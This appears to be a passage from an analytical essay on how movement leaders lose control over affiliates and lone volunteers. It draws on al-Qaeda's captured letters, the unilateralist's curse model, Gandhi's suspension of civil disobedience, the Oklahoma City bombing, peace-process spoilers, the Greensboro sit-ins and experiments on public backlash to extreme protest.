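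A leader may object to an attack on moral grounds, because he thinks the killing is wrong, or on strategic grounds, because he thinks it will cost him support. A volunteer who knows no politics can follow a moral rule, such as one against killing people at prayer. A strategic rule is harder to follow from a distance because it depends on whom the leader hopes to win over at the time, and he may drop it when circumstances change.

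Al-Qaeda's leaders objected to indiscriminate attacks on both religious and practical grounds. In a May 2010 letter quoted by the Lincoln Daily News (2012), bin Laden wrote that God would hold al-Qaeda responsible for the deaths and that "in practical terms" they did great damage to the message of jihad. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2014), the Iraqi branch's violence had made many of the leaders uneasy on religious grounds years earlier, but they worried even more about their public image.

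### Zawahiri, Zarqawi and the war in Iraq

On 9 July 2005 Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's deputy and later his successor, wrote to Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the commander of al-Qaeda's affiliate in Iraq, to object to the killing of Shia civilians and the slaughter of hostages. *Al Qaeda Leader's Letter Questions Zarqawi Tactics* (Garamone, 2005) reports that he repeatedly called the Shia collaborators, but wanted Zarqawi to deal with the Americans first and the Shia afterwards. He objected because al-Qaeda was fighting a media battle for the loyalty of Muslims and the killings looked bad on television. He warned that Muslims would "never find palatable" the scenes of slaughter (Washington Times, 2005).

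Zawahiri's objection to indiscriminate attacks was meant to be temporary. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence published his letter with a press release, *Letter from al-Zawahiri to al-Zarqawi* (2005), which summarised one of the letter's themes as the need to keep popular support "at least until jihadist rule has been established".

Al-Zawahiri could do little besides argue. His letter to al-Zarqawi included a request for financial support, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Is al-Zawahiri's Letter to al-Zarqawi a Fake?*, so he could hardly threaten to cut off his subordinate's funds.

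Zarqawi may not have received this letter, so it is hard to say whether he disobeyed it. Garamone reports that the Americans intercepted it. They published it on 11 October 2005, so he could have read it then, but some people doubted at the time that it was genuine, and he could have dismissed it as a forgery. In November his group bombed hotels in Amman, Jordan.

A second letter did reach Zarqawi. American forces found it in the safe house near Baqouba where they killed him in June 2006. The long letter was signed by "Atiyah", almost certainly Atiyah Abd al-Rahman, later bin Laden's chief of staff. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Letter Exposes New Leader in Al-Qa`ida High Command* (2006) contains a translation. Atiyah confirmed that Zawahiri's earlier letter was authentic. He told Zarqawi to stop killing popular Sunni leaders and complained that the Amman bombings had alienated Sunnis.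 He wrote that military action must serve policy, and cited Algeria as a warning against celebrating successful attacks that lose the sympathy of ordinary Muslims.

Atiyah mostly wanted advance notice. Zarqawi was to consult bin Laden and Zawahiri before declaring war on the Shia, taking the fight to neighbouring countries or mounting any very large operation. This required messengers, so Atiyah asked Zarqawi to send some to Waziristan, in Pakistan's tribal areas, because Zarqawi had men whom the authorities had not yet identified. Atiyah wrote that preparing these messengers mattered more than preparing men for operations like the one in Amman. As the security-control trade-off would predict, he was accepting a greater risk of discovery in exchange for a veto, though Zarqawi's men would bear most of that risk.

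His tone suggests he could do little if Zarqawi refused. He wrote "You are better than us", and he gave a command about the messengers but conceded in the same sentence that "I have nothing except these words".

Zarqawi died within months, so his response is hard to judge, but his successors' record is more informative. In the autumn of 2006 the Iraqi branch combined with other cells to form the Islamic State of Iraq. Time's *Iraqi Insurgents Chastise Al-Qaeda* describes an open letter in which the Islamic Army in Iraq, a rival insurgent group, asked bin Laden to "bring in line" his people there, who were attacking Sunnis and other jihadists. The Long War Journal's *Intercepted Letters from al-Qaeda Leaders Shed Light on State of Network* (2008) reports that captured correspondence indicated that al-Qaeda's leaders had lost confidence in the new commander too by 2008. Because the branch was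 still not under control after the change of commander, it is harder to attribute the whole quarrel to Zarqawi's personality.

### Bin Laden's letters of 2010

By 2010 bin Laden was complaining about groups in several countries. After one of his senior lieutenants died in late May of that year, he wrote at length to Atiyah, whom he was appointing as the replacement. He wrote that the regional groups' mistakes had killed thousands of Muslim civilians unnecessarily, and that he wanted a "new phase" in which jihadists would regain Muslims' trust. The Combating Terrorism Center notes that he also told Atiyah to draft a memorandum bringing the regional groups' operations and media work under al-Qaeda's central leadership.

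This went further than what Atiyah had asked of Zarqawi, because bin Laden wanted central control of operations everywhere. In the meantime, he wrote of "the need to cancel other attacks" that might kill civilians in Muslim countries and asked every regional commander to concentrate on "controlling the military work", as quoted in NDTV's *Osama documents released*. His rule against Muslim deaths still allowed exceptions.

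The Combating Terrorism Center's *Letter Regarding Al Qaida Strategy* (2013) translates a passage that calls for concentrating attacks on Americans. It compares the enemy to a tree with a trunk 50 centimetres thick. The trunk was the United States, and the branches were countries such as its NATO allies and the Arab states. Al-Qaeda was a man with a saw and limited strength. If he had cut through 30 centimetres of the trunk and then saw a chance to cut the branch that stood for the United Kingdom, he was to ignore it. By the same reasoning, fighters in Afghanistan who could attack American, allied or Afghan army vehicles were to choose the American ones, even if these held the fewest soldiers.

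Bin Laden vetoed different attacks for different reasons. He thought killing Muslim bystanders was sinful and damaging. In this passage, his only objection to attacking Britain was that it would waste scarce effort. An affiliate could therefore attack an enemy al-Qaeda hated and still choose an unwanted target.

Bin Laden's advice had little visible effect in Pakistan. In May 2012, a year after his death, the Lincoln Daily News reported that his allies had not necessarily heeded it, and that the Pakistani Taliban were suspected of persistent bombings there, including one that had just killed 16 people in a market.

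### The Pakistani Taliban

The Pakistani Taliban, an alliance of militant groups based in the tribal areas, had looser ties to al-Qaeda than the Iraqi branch. In papers that the US government later released and the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported on, bin Laden wrote that the jihadist work in Pakistan was "almost self-sufficient" and that the groups which had not joined al-Qaeda were no less than those which had. This meant that he relied on people who had never promised to obey him.

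On 3 December 2010 Atiyah and the cleric Abu Yahya al-Libi wrote to the movement's leader, Hakimullah Mehsud. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's summary, they objected to his group's killing of Muslim civilians, its kidnappings, and the powers and privileges he was claiming for himself. The Long War Journal's *Bin Laden docs* (2012) presents this as al-Qaeda "clearly asserting its authority" over the group. The letter's tone supports that reading, but a superior can assert authority without having much, and Atiyah had given Zarqawi orders too.

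The leaders also tried to change the movement's rules. Mehsud's men had sent al-Qaeda a document for comment, apparently a code of conduct. In a reply that ODNI published, al-Qaeda wrote that the document was not suitable for controlling the movement on many points, general and detailed. The exchange at least suggests that Mehsud thought al-Qaeda's opinion worth asking for.

Al-Qaeda sometimes responded to an unwanted attack by seeking a denial of responsibility. After an attack in Lahore on Barelvis, Sunni Muslims whom al-Qaeda regards as polytheists, one of its officials reported telling Mehsud to declare that his men "had no connection to it". In the same letter, also from the ODNI collection, he wrote that the right method with such sects was to preach to them. He objected to the attack, but by then he could usefully instruct Mehsud only on what to say about responsibility for it.

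### Gadahn's advice to break publicly

Adam Gadahn, an American who served as a spokesman for al-Qaeda, thought denials and private rebukes had both failed. In a letter from late January 2011, Gadahn (2011) asked the leadership to declare publicly that it had cut ties with the Islamic State of Iraq. The Combating Terrorism Center believes he also wanted a public break with the Pakistani Taliban.

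An attack on a Catholic church in Baghdad a few months earlier had provoked Gadahn. He had been collecting material for a message to the Irish, whom he thought promising because they sympathised with the Palestinians, had kept their troops out of the American-led wars and were angry with their own church. The attack made him hesitate. The gunmen had threatened to kill their hostages unless the Coptic Church released two women, and Gadahn pointed out that the Catholics had no ties with the Copts and so could not meet the demand. He asked his readers to imagine an armed group seizing a Sunni mosque in Fallujah and threatening the worshippers until the Shia freed prisoners in the Iranian city of Qom.

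The Iraqi group's attack on Christians is a fairly clear example of an information gap. The attackers misunderstood who their victims were, and they either didn't know or didn't care that al-Qaeda hoped to appeal to Catholics. There was also a preference gap, since Gadahn believed the group attacked Christians mainly because it took its own state seriously and wanted them to pay it a tax.

His objections to attacks on Christians were more openly strategic than his objections to attacks on Muslims. He wrote that rulings permitting the killing of unbelievers were beside the point, because the question was one of interests and priorities. He called attacks on mosques forbidden, and he listed more than a dozen attacks on mosques, markets and other public places, mostly in Pakistan. One bomb, set off in a mosque during Eid prayers, missed the politician it was meant for and killed more than fifty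 villagers. Another, set off at a ball game because a few members of a local peace committee were there, killed about 100 people. He took some of his details from newspapers and admitted that he couldn't vouch for all of them.

Gadahn's list does not fully fit the theory that civilians die because low-ranking members slip out of their leaders' control. He said Baitullah Mehsud, Hakimullah's predecessor, had ordered the Eid bombing, and he blamed named commanders pursuing local enemies for several of the other attacks. For bin Laden these attacks were a loss of control, but the men who carried them out may well have been obeying their own leaders.

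Gadahn wrote that private advice to such groups had failed in most cases. His colleagues still preferred it because a public quarrel might split the movement and expose its weaknesses. Atiyah had conceded in a draft ruling that jihadist groups might be behind some of the market bombings, but colleagues persuaded him to delete the paragraph. Gadahn replied that the bombings themselves were the greater embarrassment. He also argued that a public wrong needs a public answer, because the answer may deter others planning the same thing. Private advice was hard to give because the leaders were in hiding, could seldom meet anyone, and did not always know who was responsible.

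Gadahn enclosed a draft statement in which al-Qaeda would denounce attacks on Muslims in mosques, markets and streets, and promise measures against any of its own people found to be involved. Fighters were to refuse unlawful orders, even from their own commander, and report such plans to a trusted leader, but never to the police. A man who was unsure and could not reach a scholar should consult his own heart. Gadahn also liked a colleague's idea of ending propaganda videos with short warnings, such as one against bombing mosques and markets.

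The leadership took three years to follow his main advice. Al-Qaeda expelled its Iraqi affiliate in February 2014, by which time the group had spread into Syria and was openly defying Zawahiri.

### The guidelines of 2013

Zawahiri published his own rules, *General Guidelines for the Work of Jihad*, on 14 September 2013. According to Orton's *Al-Qaeda Issues Strategic Guidelines for Jihadist Warfare* (2015), this was three months after the Islamic State had rejected his demand that it go back to Iraq, and the two organisations were already arguing publicly and, in places, fighting each other.

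The rules covered many of the complaints in the letters. Jihadology's *The Clairvoyant* lists several of them. Fighters were to leave Shia, Ismailis and some Sufis alone unless those groups fought Sunnis, and not to interfere with Christian, Sikh and Hindu communities in Muslim lands. They were not to kill women and children who took no part in the fighting, and should spare enemies' families "as much as possible". They were also not to attack enemies in mosques, markets or gatherings where those enemies mixed with Muslims or with people not fighting al-Qaeda.

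A few weeks later, the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, published an analysis of the document. *Zawahiri's Latest Message* (2013) calls it a public scolding of the affiliates' leaders, unusual because Zawahiri spent much more time on what not to do than on what to do. He also seemed to imply that jihadists could go back to killing their local adversaries once they had dealt with the United States and the West. If that reading is right, his veto was as temporary as it had been in 2005.

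By publishing the guidelines, Zawahiri did part of what Gadahn had recommended. The Islamic State ignored them. The analysis on Jihadology concludes that they probably influenced how al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen responded to later events, but acknowledges that there is no definitive proof. When the guidelines appeared, Dawn noted that al-Qaeda's affiliates were largely autonomous.

When al-Qaeda expelled the Islamic State, it ended its formal responsibility for the group's choice of victims but also gave up whatever influence Zawahiri still had over it. The expulsion may have protected Zawahiri's reputation, but it did not make the group's victims any safer.

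### How much control al-Qaeda had

Analysts began to argue about what bin Laden's letters prove as soon as the first seventeen documents came out in May 2012. The documents were written between September 2006 and April 2011 and total 175 pages in Arabic. The Combating Terrorism Center considered bin Laden's apparent loss of control over the regional groups the most compelling story in them.

Gunpowder & Lead's *Assessing Interpretations of the New Bin Laden Documents* (2012), a blog post published four days after the release, disputes this. It argues that the letters prove bin Laden was frustrated, not that he was powerless. To find out whether he had control, an analyst would have to separate his orders from his advice and then compare the orders with what happened. When bin Laden wrote to the leader of the Somali group al-Shabaab about attacks on African Union troops, he seems to have been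 giving advice from far away. When he wanted al-Qaeda's men out of Waziristan, he gave an order and suggested the Afghan province of Zabul as a refuge. People in Zabul noticed more Arabs at about that time, though the post adds that the two may be unconnected.

This criticism of the method is sound. Complaints are also a biased sample, because a leader has no reason to write an angry letter about an attack that went the way he wanted. The seventeen documents, which the Center compared to the sleeve of a jacket, probably make al-Qaeda look more disobedient than it was.

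The post's best evidence of deference concerns appointments, though. The Yemeni branch asked for bin Laden's blessing before promoting the preacher Anwar al-Awlaki. Bin Laden also had some say over who could formally use al-Qaeda's name. He declined to announce a merger with al-Shabaab, and in December 2010 a senior colleague, possibly Zawahiri, wrote to ask him to reconsider, according to the Combating Terrorism Center. An affiliate could defer to him on both matters and still choose its own targets. On targets in Iraq and Pakistan, the repeated complaints and continuing attacks make the Center's reading more convincing.

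Later releases added detail, including the comments on the Pakistani Taliban's code and the instruction to deny the Lahore attack, but did not change the general picture much. Nelly Lahoud, who worked on the 2012 study, went on to read far more of the captured papers for her book *The Bin Laden Papers* (2022). She argued that the American response to 11 September had largely broken al-Qaeda's central organisation, which could do little abroad itself in the following years. If so, bin Laden depended on groups he disapproved of for much of the violence done in al-Qaeda's name. That would help explain why he was slow to disown them, and any leader with a weak organisation and active admirers will be tempted to do the same.

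### From affiliates to strangers

Bin Laden, Atiyah and Zawahiri were complaining about organised groups, whose commanders they could identify and reach by courier. Their letters give only limited support to the idea that the problem must be much worse with strangers, to whom a leader cannot write. The commanders who could receive the letters mostly carried on as before, so losing that channel would do little to reduce a leader's control.

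Commanders also chose unwanted targets for reasons that an outside volunteer usually lacks. The Iraqi group wanted to tax Christians. The Pakistani Taliban's commanders wanted to kill tribal rivals, and Gadahn traced one mosque bombing to a feud between two militant factions. A lone sympathiser in Europe has no territory to tax and no rival militia. He may have private grievances, and he may be less stable than a commander who has kept an organisation together, so his preferences may also differ from the leader's, though not necessarily by more than a commander's do.

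The harm from a volunteer's mistakes also depends on where the volunteer lives. Affiliates in Pakistan and Iraq killed Muslims partly because their enemies lived among Muslims. Most of the people near a volunteer in the United States are Americans, whom bin Laden wanted to attack anyway. In the simplified model used earlier, if a wrong target did four times as much harm as a right one did good, as may roughly be the case in Pakistan, a leader could tolerate a volunteer who was wrong one time in five. If a wrong target in a Western country did only half as much harm as a right one did good, the leader could tolerate one who was wrong two times in three. These numbers are invented, and some attacks in the West, such as those on children, might disgust Muslims as much as a bomb in Peshawar. Still, a leader with bin Laden's aims could reasonably tolerate worse judgement from a stranger in America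 than from an ally in Pakistan.

Bin Laden's comparison with the tree also applies differently to strangers. He wanted to ignore the British branch because his strength was limited and every cut there meant one fewer in the trunk. A self-starting volunteer in Britain uses none of al-Qaeda's strength, so his attack might be a welcome bonus, unless it led Britain to fight harder or distracted other volunteers from the United States. A stranger who had closely read bin Laden's instructions to his affiliates could therefore still be unsure what bin Laden wanted from him.

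In other respects a stranger is harder to restrain, because a person planning alone has nobody present to object to the choice of target. Gadahn tells of a party of fighters waiting to ambush an army patrol in Pakistan's Kurram area. When somebody asked what they would do if the patrol did not come, the leader of the local Taliban proposed attacking Shia or, failing that, passers-by. The commander of the visiting fighters objected angrily, and the local leader, embarrassed, said he had been joking.

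Another of Gadahn's stories comes closest to describing a self-starter. He told a young man, the son of Arab immigrants, that al-Qaeda's leaders and scholars opposed the bombing of mosques in Pakistan. The young man replied that most mosques there were now "mosques of evil", full of informers and government employees. He based this on what his father had told him about a commentary on the Qur'an by Sayyid Qutb, the Egyptian writer whose books did much to inspire modern jihadism. Gadahn answered that the young man could at least tear the buildings down without killing the people praying in them. Gadahn never found out whether he had convinced him.

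A letter would have told the young man nothing new, because he had just heard what the leaders wanted. He thought that he had a higher authority. Commanders also quote scholars against al-Qaeda, as the Iraqi group did about Christians, but a commander who defies al-Qaeda risks losing its name and approval, which are valuable to him. A movement inspires strangers by teaching them that the cause obliges them to act without waiting for orders, and they can use the same teaching to overrule its leaders. Controlling volunteers is therefore a different kind of problem from controlling commanders, and would be even if a leader could write to every volunteer.

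A leader can still publish rules, and strangers may even take them more seriously than Hakimullah Mehsud took the letters sent to him, since they admire the leader and have no organisation of their own to look after. But strangers will find the exceptions hard to apply. Zawahiri allowed attacks on Shia who fought Sunnis, and a commander who was unsure whether this applied could send a messenger to ask. A stranger has to decide for himself, probably after he has chosen a target. He may also notice that al-Qaeda breaks its own rules. Gadahn had heard that its men had attacked a military mosque in Rawalpindi, and he seems to have thought this excusable because only people with a membership card could enter. Someone who knew only about the ban on attacking mosques and the attack itself would have to guess at the reason.

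## Bad timing when any one volunteer can act

Al-Qaeda's leaders lost control of targets partly because their allies wanted different things or misunderstood who their victims were. A leader can lose control of timing without either problem. If he wants his followers to hold back for a few months while he negotiates, any one of them can end the pause by acting.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analysed a general version of this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Every member of a group wants what is best for all, and any member can take a step that affects everybody. Each judges the step for herself and takes it if she thinks it will do more good than harm. If the step is actually a bad idea, the more people who could take it, the more likely it is that at least one of them will overrate it. They call this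 the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is the introduction of the European rabbit to Australia. Many people could have introduced it, and in 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, did, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm.

In their model the step has a true value, V*, which nobody knows. Each of N people sees V* plus a random error of her own, and acts if the result is above zero. If F(x) is the chance that an error is smaller than x, then the chance that one person acts on a bad idea is

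p = 1 − F(−V*),

and the chance that at least one of the N does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and V* is −1, so the step is bad by about the size of a typical error. One person deciding alone would wrongly act about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that somebody acts is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%.

Nobody in this model is selfish, reckless or inclined towards action. The group's average estimate is good and improves as the group grows, but the most enthusiastic member makes the decision. Her estimate gets worse as the group grows because it is the highest of a larger number of guesses.

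The model assumes that everyone shares the goal, that their errors are independent, that a single act is enough, and that the act has the same value whoever does it. In movements, the value often does depend on who acts. Berkman's attack on Frick would presumably have hurt the Homestead workers more if he had been one of them. The assumption of a shared goal fails wherever there is a preference gap. This usually makes matters worse, because some volunteers will then act at a bad moment even if they judge it correctly.

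Bostrom and colleagues show that sensible people could correct for the curse without talking to one another. Each would reason that, if she alone thought the moment was right, she had probably made a mistake, and so would require a higher estimate before acting. If the true values of possible steps are centred on zero and vary as much as people's errors do, the best cut-off is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four, instead of zero. But each person normally needs some idea of how many others are in her position, which a self-starting volunteer rarely has.

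### A thousand volunteers

In the model, everyone decides once. But a leader who wants to delay action has to do so for many days, and his volunteers can reconsider on each of them.

If each of 1,000 volunteers independently has a 0.2% chance of acting in a given month, the chance that at least one acts that month is about 86% (1 − 0.998^1000). If the leader's appeal for patience stops 900 of them from acting, the monthly chance falls to about 18%, but the chance that someone acts within a year is still about 91%.

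| Volunteers still willing to act | Chance of an act in one month | In three months | In one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 86% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 18% | 45% | 91% |
| 10 | 2% | 6% | 21% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 2.4% | 9% |

To bring the risk for a year below 10%, he has to persuade 996 of the 1,000, and it is hard to think of any appeal that has persuaded that large a share of its audience.

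In the bell-curve model, an act with a 0.2% chance of error is also a very bad idea, with a true value about 2.9 standard deviations below zero. A large enough following will therefore probably do something that nearly all of its members can see is a mistake. This conclusion depends heavily on the extreme end of the bell curve, where the model may not fit real people well.

Independence is a doubtful assumption too, because volunteers follow the same news and get angry at the same things. Suppose that in nine months out of ten nobody would act, and that in the tenth each of the 1,000 has a 2% chance of acting. Each volunteer's average chance is still 0.2% a month. The chance that anyone acts falls to about 10% in a given month and about 72% over a year, but in the bad month about twenty people act. A shared mood therefore gives the leader longer quiet spells and worse outbreaks. The outbreaks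 are also likely to follow events that anger people, such as a massacre or a humiliating concession, which may be when he most needs calm.

Unlike a shared mood, imitation can't start until somebody has acted, so the chance of a first act in the month is still 86%. After that, each act may raise or lower the chance of the next, depending on how sympathisers think it went.

### Gandhi and Chauri Chaura

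At the start of 1922 Mohandas Gandhi was preparing to escalate the Non-Cooperation Movement, in which Indians had been boycotting British courts, schools and cloth. On 1 February he wrote to the viceroy, giving him seven days to change course before mass civil disobedience began in Bardoli. He thought this rural district in Gujarat was disciplined enough to stay peaceful. Before the week was up, police at Chauri Chaura, more than a thousand kilometres away in northern India, fired on a procession of the movement's volunteers. The crowd drove the police back into their station, set fire to it and killed twenty-two or twenty-three policemen. On 12 February, at Gandhi's urging, the leadership of the Indian National Congress called off the campaign.

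These volunteers were not quite self-starters, because local organisers had enrolled them and asked them to sign a pledge that included non-violence. But Gandhi had no dealings with them, and they attacked entirely on their own initiative. Historian Shahid Amin's *Event, Metaphor, Memory* (1995) describes a crowd that cheered for Gandhi while breaking the main rule of his campaign.

The unilateralist's curse explains only part of this, because nobody in the crowd was calmly estimating the value of an initiative. Police had beaten one of the volunteers a few days before, and then they opened fire. A better explanation is that with volunteers in thousands of villages, and police provoking some of them, one village was likely to fight back sooner or later.

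Gandhi saw the killings at Chauri Chaura as part of a wider mood in the movement. In a letter to Jawaharlal Nehru, then in prison and later India's first prime minister, he said that people in Calcutta, Allahabad and Punjab had already written to warn him that his followers were becoming aggressive. If he was right, similar violence would have followed elsewhere, and starting in Bardoli would have been reckless.

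Many of Gandhi's colleagues were furious. Subhas Chandra Bose, a younger Congress leader, called it a national calamity to retreat when public enthusiasm was near its height. Motilal Nehru, Jawaharlal's father, reportedly asked why a town at the foot of the Himalayas should be punished for the failure of a village at India's southern tip. The government arrested Gandhi in March, and there was little protest. Jawaharlal resented the retreat at the time, but in his autobiography (1936) he conceded that it had probably been right, because the movement's organisation and discipline were already falling apart. Nobody can know what the Bardoli campaign would have achieved, but a crowd Gandhi had never met forced him to decide within days whether to change his timetable or his principles.

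### William Pierce and the Oklahoma City bombing

William Pierce, a physicist turned neo-Nazi, led a group called the National Alliance and wrote *The Turner Diaries*, a 1978 novel about a white supremacist revolution in the United States. *The Turner Legacy* (Berger, 2016) ties the novel to at least 200 murders. Most of the victims died on 19 April 1995, when Timothy McVeigh bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. McVeigh had pressed copies of the novel on friends and fellow soldiers for years. There is no evidence that he and Pierce ever met, but McVeigh's telephone records show that he tried to reach the National Alliance before the bombing.

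McVeigh chose the date of the Oklahoma City bombing because it was the second anniversary of the deadly end of the FBI's siege of a religious sect at Waco, Texas, which he resented. Berger thinks he probably expected to set off the revolution described in the novel *The Turner Diaries*. Instead, many in the antigovernment movement were appalled, and others feared a crackdown.

Pierce's comments on the Oklahoma City bombing varied. He is sometimes remembered as having objected that it came too early, and he did say something like that. A week after the bombing, Vertefeuille (1995), in *Did Book Inspire Oklahoma City Bombing?*, reported that Pierce would be surprised, but couldn't say he would be upset, if his novel had inspired it. He expected the government to use the bombing to justify more surveillance. An essay from the same year, printed in Patheos' *After the Massacre* (2018), has him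 calling the attack "desperate and foolish". In a radio address soon after the bombing, he predicted "planned, organized terrorism" before long. In 2000 he talked of doing things "Timothy McVeigh's way" if necessary. In 2001 he told a reporter that he wouldn't have chosen to do what McVeigh did, but that it had probably been helpful on the whole, according to Thomas (2001), in *Behind a Book That Inspired McVeigh*. Berger describes him as approving on some occasions, disapproving on others, and sometimes commenting only that the time was not right.

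These are all public statements and so weaker evidence than al-Qaeda's captured letters. The complaint about timing was also convenient for Pierce, because it let him distance himself from McVeigh without renouncing violence, which his readers would have noticed. Still, he had thought about the problem long before 1995. In the novel, the revolutionaries' attacks inspire imitators outside the organisation, and the narrator grumbles that "every nut with an ax to grind" has joined in.

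The book also gave its readers a poor sense of timing. It put the start of the revolution in 1991, and some later readers tried to fit their own attacks into its timeline. One of three men who murdered a Black man in Jasper, Texas, in 1998 told police that they were "starting The Turner Diaries early". David Copeland, who bombed Black and gay targets in London in 1999, expected the uprising to come in 2000.

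Its narrator also despises "the talkers", sympathisers who agree with the cause and do nothing. Someone who believes him can explain everyone else's inaction as cowardice. In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, that inaction is the best evidence a person has that her own estimate is too high.

### Volunteers who misjudge the moment and spoilers

McVeigh wanted the revolution to succeed but misjudged how people would react, whereas a spoiler wants the leader's plan to fail. Bostrom and colleagues use "spoiling" differently, for any case where one person can block an initiative that needs everyone, even if that person has the best intentions. A truce is such an initiative, so well-meaning volunteers and saboteurs can break it in the same way.

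Kydd and Walter (2002) study this kind of deliberate sabotage in *Sabotaging the Peace*. They argue that extremists who attack during peace talks are usually acting strategically, exploiting distrust between the moderates on the two sides. Their model predicts that such attacks are most likely to wreck the talks when the side under attack believes the moderates it is negotiating with are strong, because it then assumes they could have stopped the attack and suspects they chose not to.

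A simple calculation, much cruder than their model, shows why. Suppose a government thinks the leader it is negotiating with is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. An attack happens 10% of the time if he is sincere and strong, and 80% of the time if he is insincere. After an attack, the government should put the chance that he is sincere at 0.05/(0.05 + 0.40), or about 11%. But if everyone knows he is weak, so that attacks happen 70% of the time even when he is sincere, the chance is 0.35/(0.35 + 0.40), or about 47%, which is close to the original 50%. A leader with many self-starting followers therefore has a good reason to admit that he can't control them, though the admission may also make the government doubt the value of a deal with him.

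Kydd and Walter apply their model to the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. In February and March 1996 Hamas, which opposed the Oslo peace accords, killed more than fifty people in a series of bombings, and in May Israelis narrowly elected Benjamin Netanyahu, a critic of the accords. An organisation planned those attacks, but a lone attacker can also be a spoiler. Yigal Amir, a student, shot the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in November 1995 to stop the accords, and no party had ordered him to.

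Spoilers sometimes fail. In August 1998, a few months after the Good Friday Agreement, the Real IRA killed 29 people with a bomb in Omagh, the deadliest single attack in Northern Ireland during the Troubles, but the agreement survived. The Real IRA had openly broken with the republican leaders who supported the peace process, so unionists had less reason to see the bombing as a sign that those leaders were acting in bad faith. This outcome fits the model, although general revulsion at the bombing may explain as much of the agreement's survival.

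The difference between a volunteer who misjudges the moment and a spoiler matters to a leader because the same information affects them in opposite ways. If he announces that the next month of talks is critical, a well-meaning volunteer will probably wait, while a spoiler will know when to strike. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 volunteers are spoilers, and that the announcement cuts the monthly chance of an attack by each of the other 990 from 0.2% to 0.02% but raises it to 2% for each spoiler. The chance of at least one attack that month is then about 33%, compared with 18% if all 1,000 were well-meaning, and the ten spoilers account for about half of the expected attacks.

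Nehru saw a related danger in Gandhi's 1922 decision. If one outbreak of violence was enough to stop the campaign, he asked in his autobiography, what about the agents provocateurs who had crept into it? A government could end such a movement by paying someone to throw a stone. Gandhi seems to have reached a similar conclusion. When he launched civil disobedience again in 1930, he announced that nobody must stop it as long as a single resister remained free or alive. He continued the campaign after revolutionaries raided the armouries at Chittagong that April.

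### The case against waiting

Leaders can misjudge the moment too, and they may tend to delay too long because they have an organisation and a position to lose. In the unilateralist's curse model, one person deciding alone about a step worth +1 wrongly holds back 16% of the time. If any of five people can take the step, the chance that all five hold back is about one in 10,000. A movement in which any volunteer can act is therefore very unlikely to miss a good moment, although the same freedom is dangerous when the moment is bad.

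Bostrom and colleagues accept that the historical record may favour people who act alone. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access presumably thought this was wrong. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post replying to the paper, emphasises this concession. The paper offers three possible explanations. People may remember the successes of mavericks better than their failures. A person who defers to the majority need not count only those able to act, and Ellsberg might have found a majority for the leak if he had included outsiders. Or societies may have been so hostile to independent action that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of it, in which case it could have done good overall. It could do the same in a movement whose leaders are too timid.

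In the American sit-ins of 1960, volunteers acted before their leaders. On 1 February four first-year students from a Black college in Greensboro, North Carolina, sat down at the whites-only lunch counter of a Woolworth's store and asked for coffee. The staff refused to serve them, and they stayed until closing time. They had decided to do it among themselves the night before, and no civil rights organisation had told them to. The national leaders of the NAACP were putting most of their effort into court cases. More students came the next day. By the end of March there had been sit-ins in 55 cities in 13 states, and on 25 July the Greensboro store began serving Black customers.

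If the first sit-in had gone badly, the students could have gone home and somebody else could have tried again in another town, whereas the harm from McVeigh's bomb was permanent. The sociologist Aldon Morris has shown that the campaign's spread also owed much to Black churches, colleges and existing activist groups. NAACP youth councils had held successful sit-ins in Wichita and Oklahoma City in 1958, but those didn't set off a campaign on the same scale. The four students couldn't have known that 1960 would be different, and the NAACP's national leaders didn't know either.

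## Backlash and who is blamed for a volunteer's act

The students at Greensboro won sympathy for a movement that had not sent them, but other volunteers have made people less sympathetic to their movements. Leaders have been held responsible for acts they neither ordered nor wanted. Backlash is a movement's loss of support and freedom to operate because of such an act.

Backlash against a volunteer's act tends to build in four steps. First, people blame the movement as well as the volunteer. Support for the movement then falls. The authorities respond with arrests, bans or new laws, which may affect many people who had no part in the act. Finally, moderates leave, or stay but fall silent, because they don't want to answer for the act.

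A volunteer's act reduces support mainly among people who blame the movement for it, since those who see it as one stranger's crime have little reason to think worse of anyone else. Bin Laden feared losing Muslim support in this way. The authorities' response depends less on what the public believes, because a government that already wants to restrict a movement can use the act even if few people blame the movement for it. A crackdown does not always end a movement. Davies-Rommetveit, Douch and colleagues, in *Emotional responses to state repression predict collective climate action intentions*, describe the evidence as mixed on whether repression inhibits or galvanises activism.

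### Experiments on extreme protest

Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) measured the fall in support in *The activist's dilemma*. They ran six experiments, with a total of 3,399 participants according to Psyciencia, and preregistered three of them, meaning they recorded their plans in advance. They defined extreme protests as those that people see as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. Participants supported movements less when they used more extreme methods, whether the cause was animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump or opposition to abortion. In five of the six experiments, participants also supported the cause itself less, largely regardless of their earlier views on it.

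The last three experiments examined why support fell. Participants judged the extreme acts immoral, felt less connected to the movement, identified with it less and so supported it less. The researchers call this a dilemma because the acts that reduce support can also draw attention to a movement and put pressure on institutions. According to PsyPost's *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* (2020), they also noted that a few dissidents may incite extreme acts in a movement that planned none. In that case, the movement loses support even though its leaders never decided that the attention was worth it.

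*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, reports the same pattern in a larger experiment with a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. All but a control group learned about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The extreme actions reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, with larger reductions for more extreme actions.

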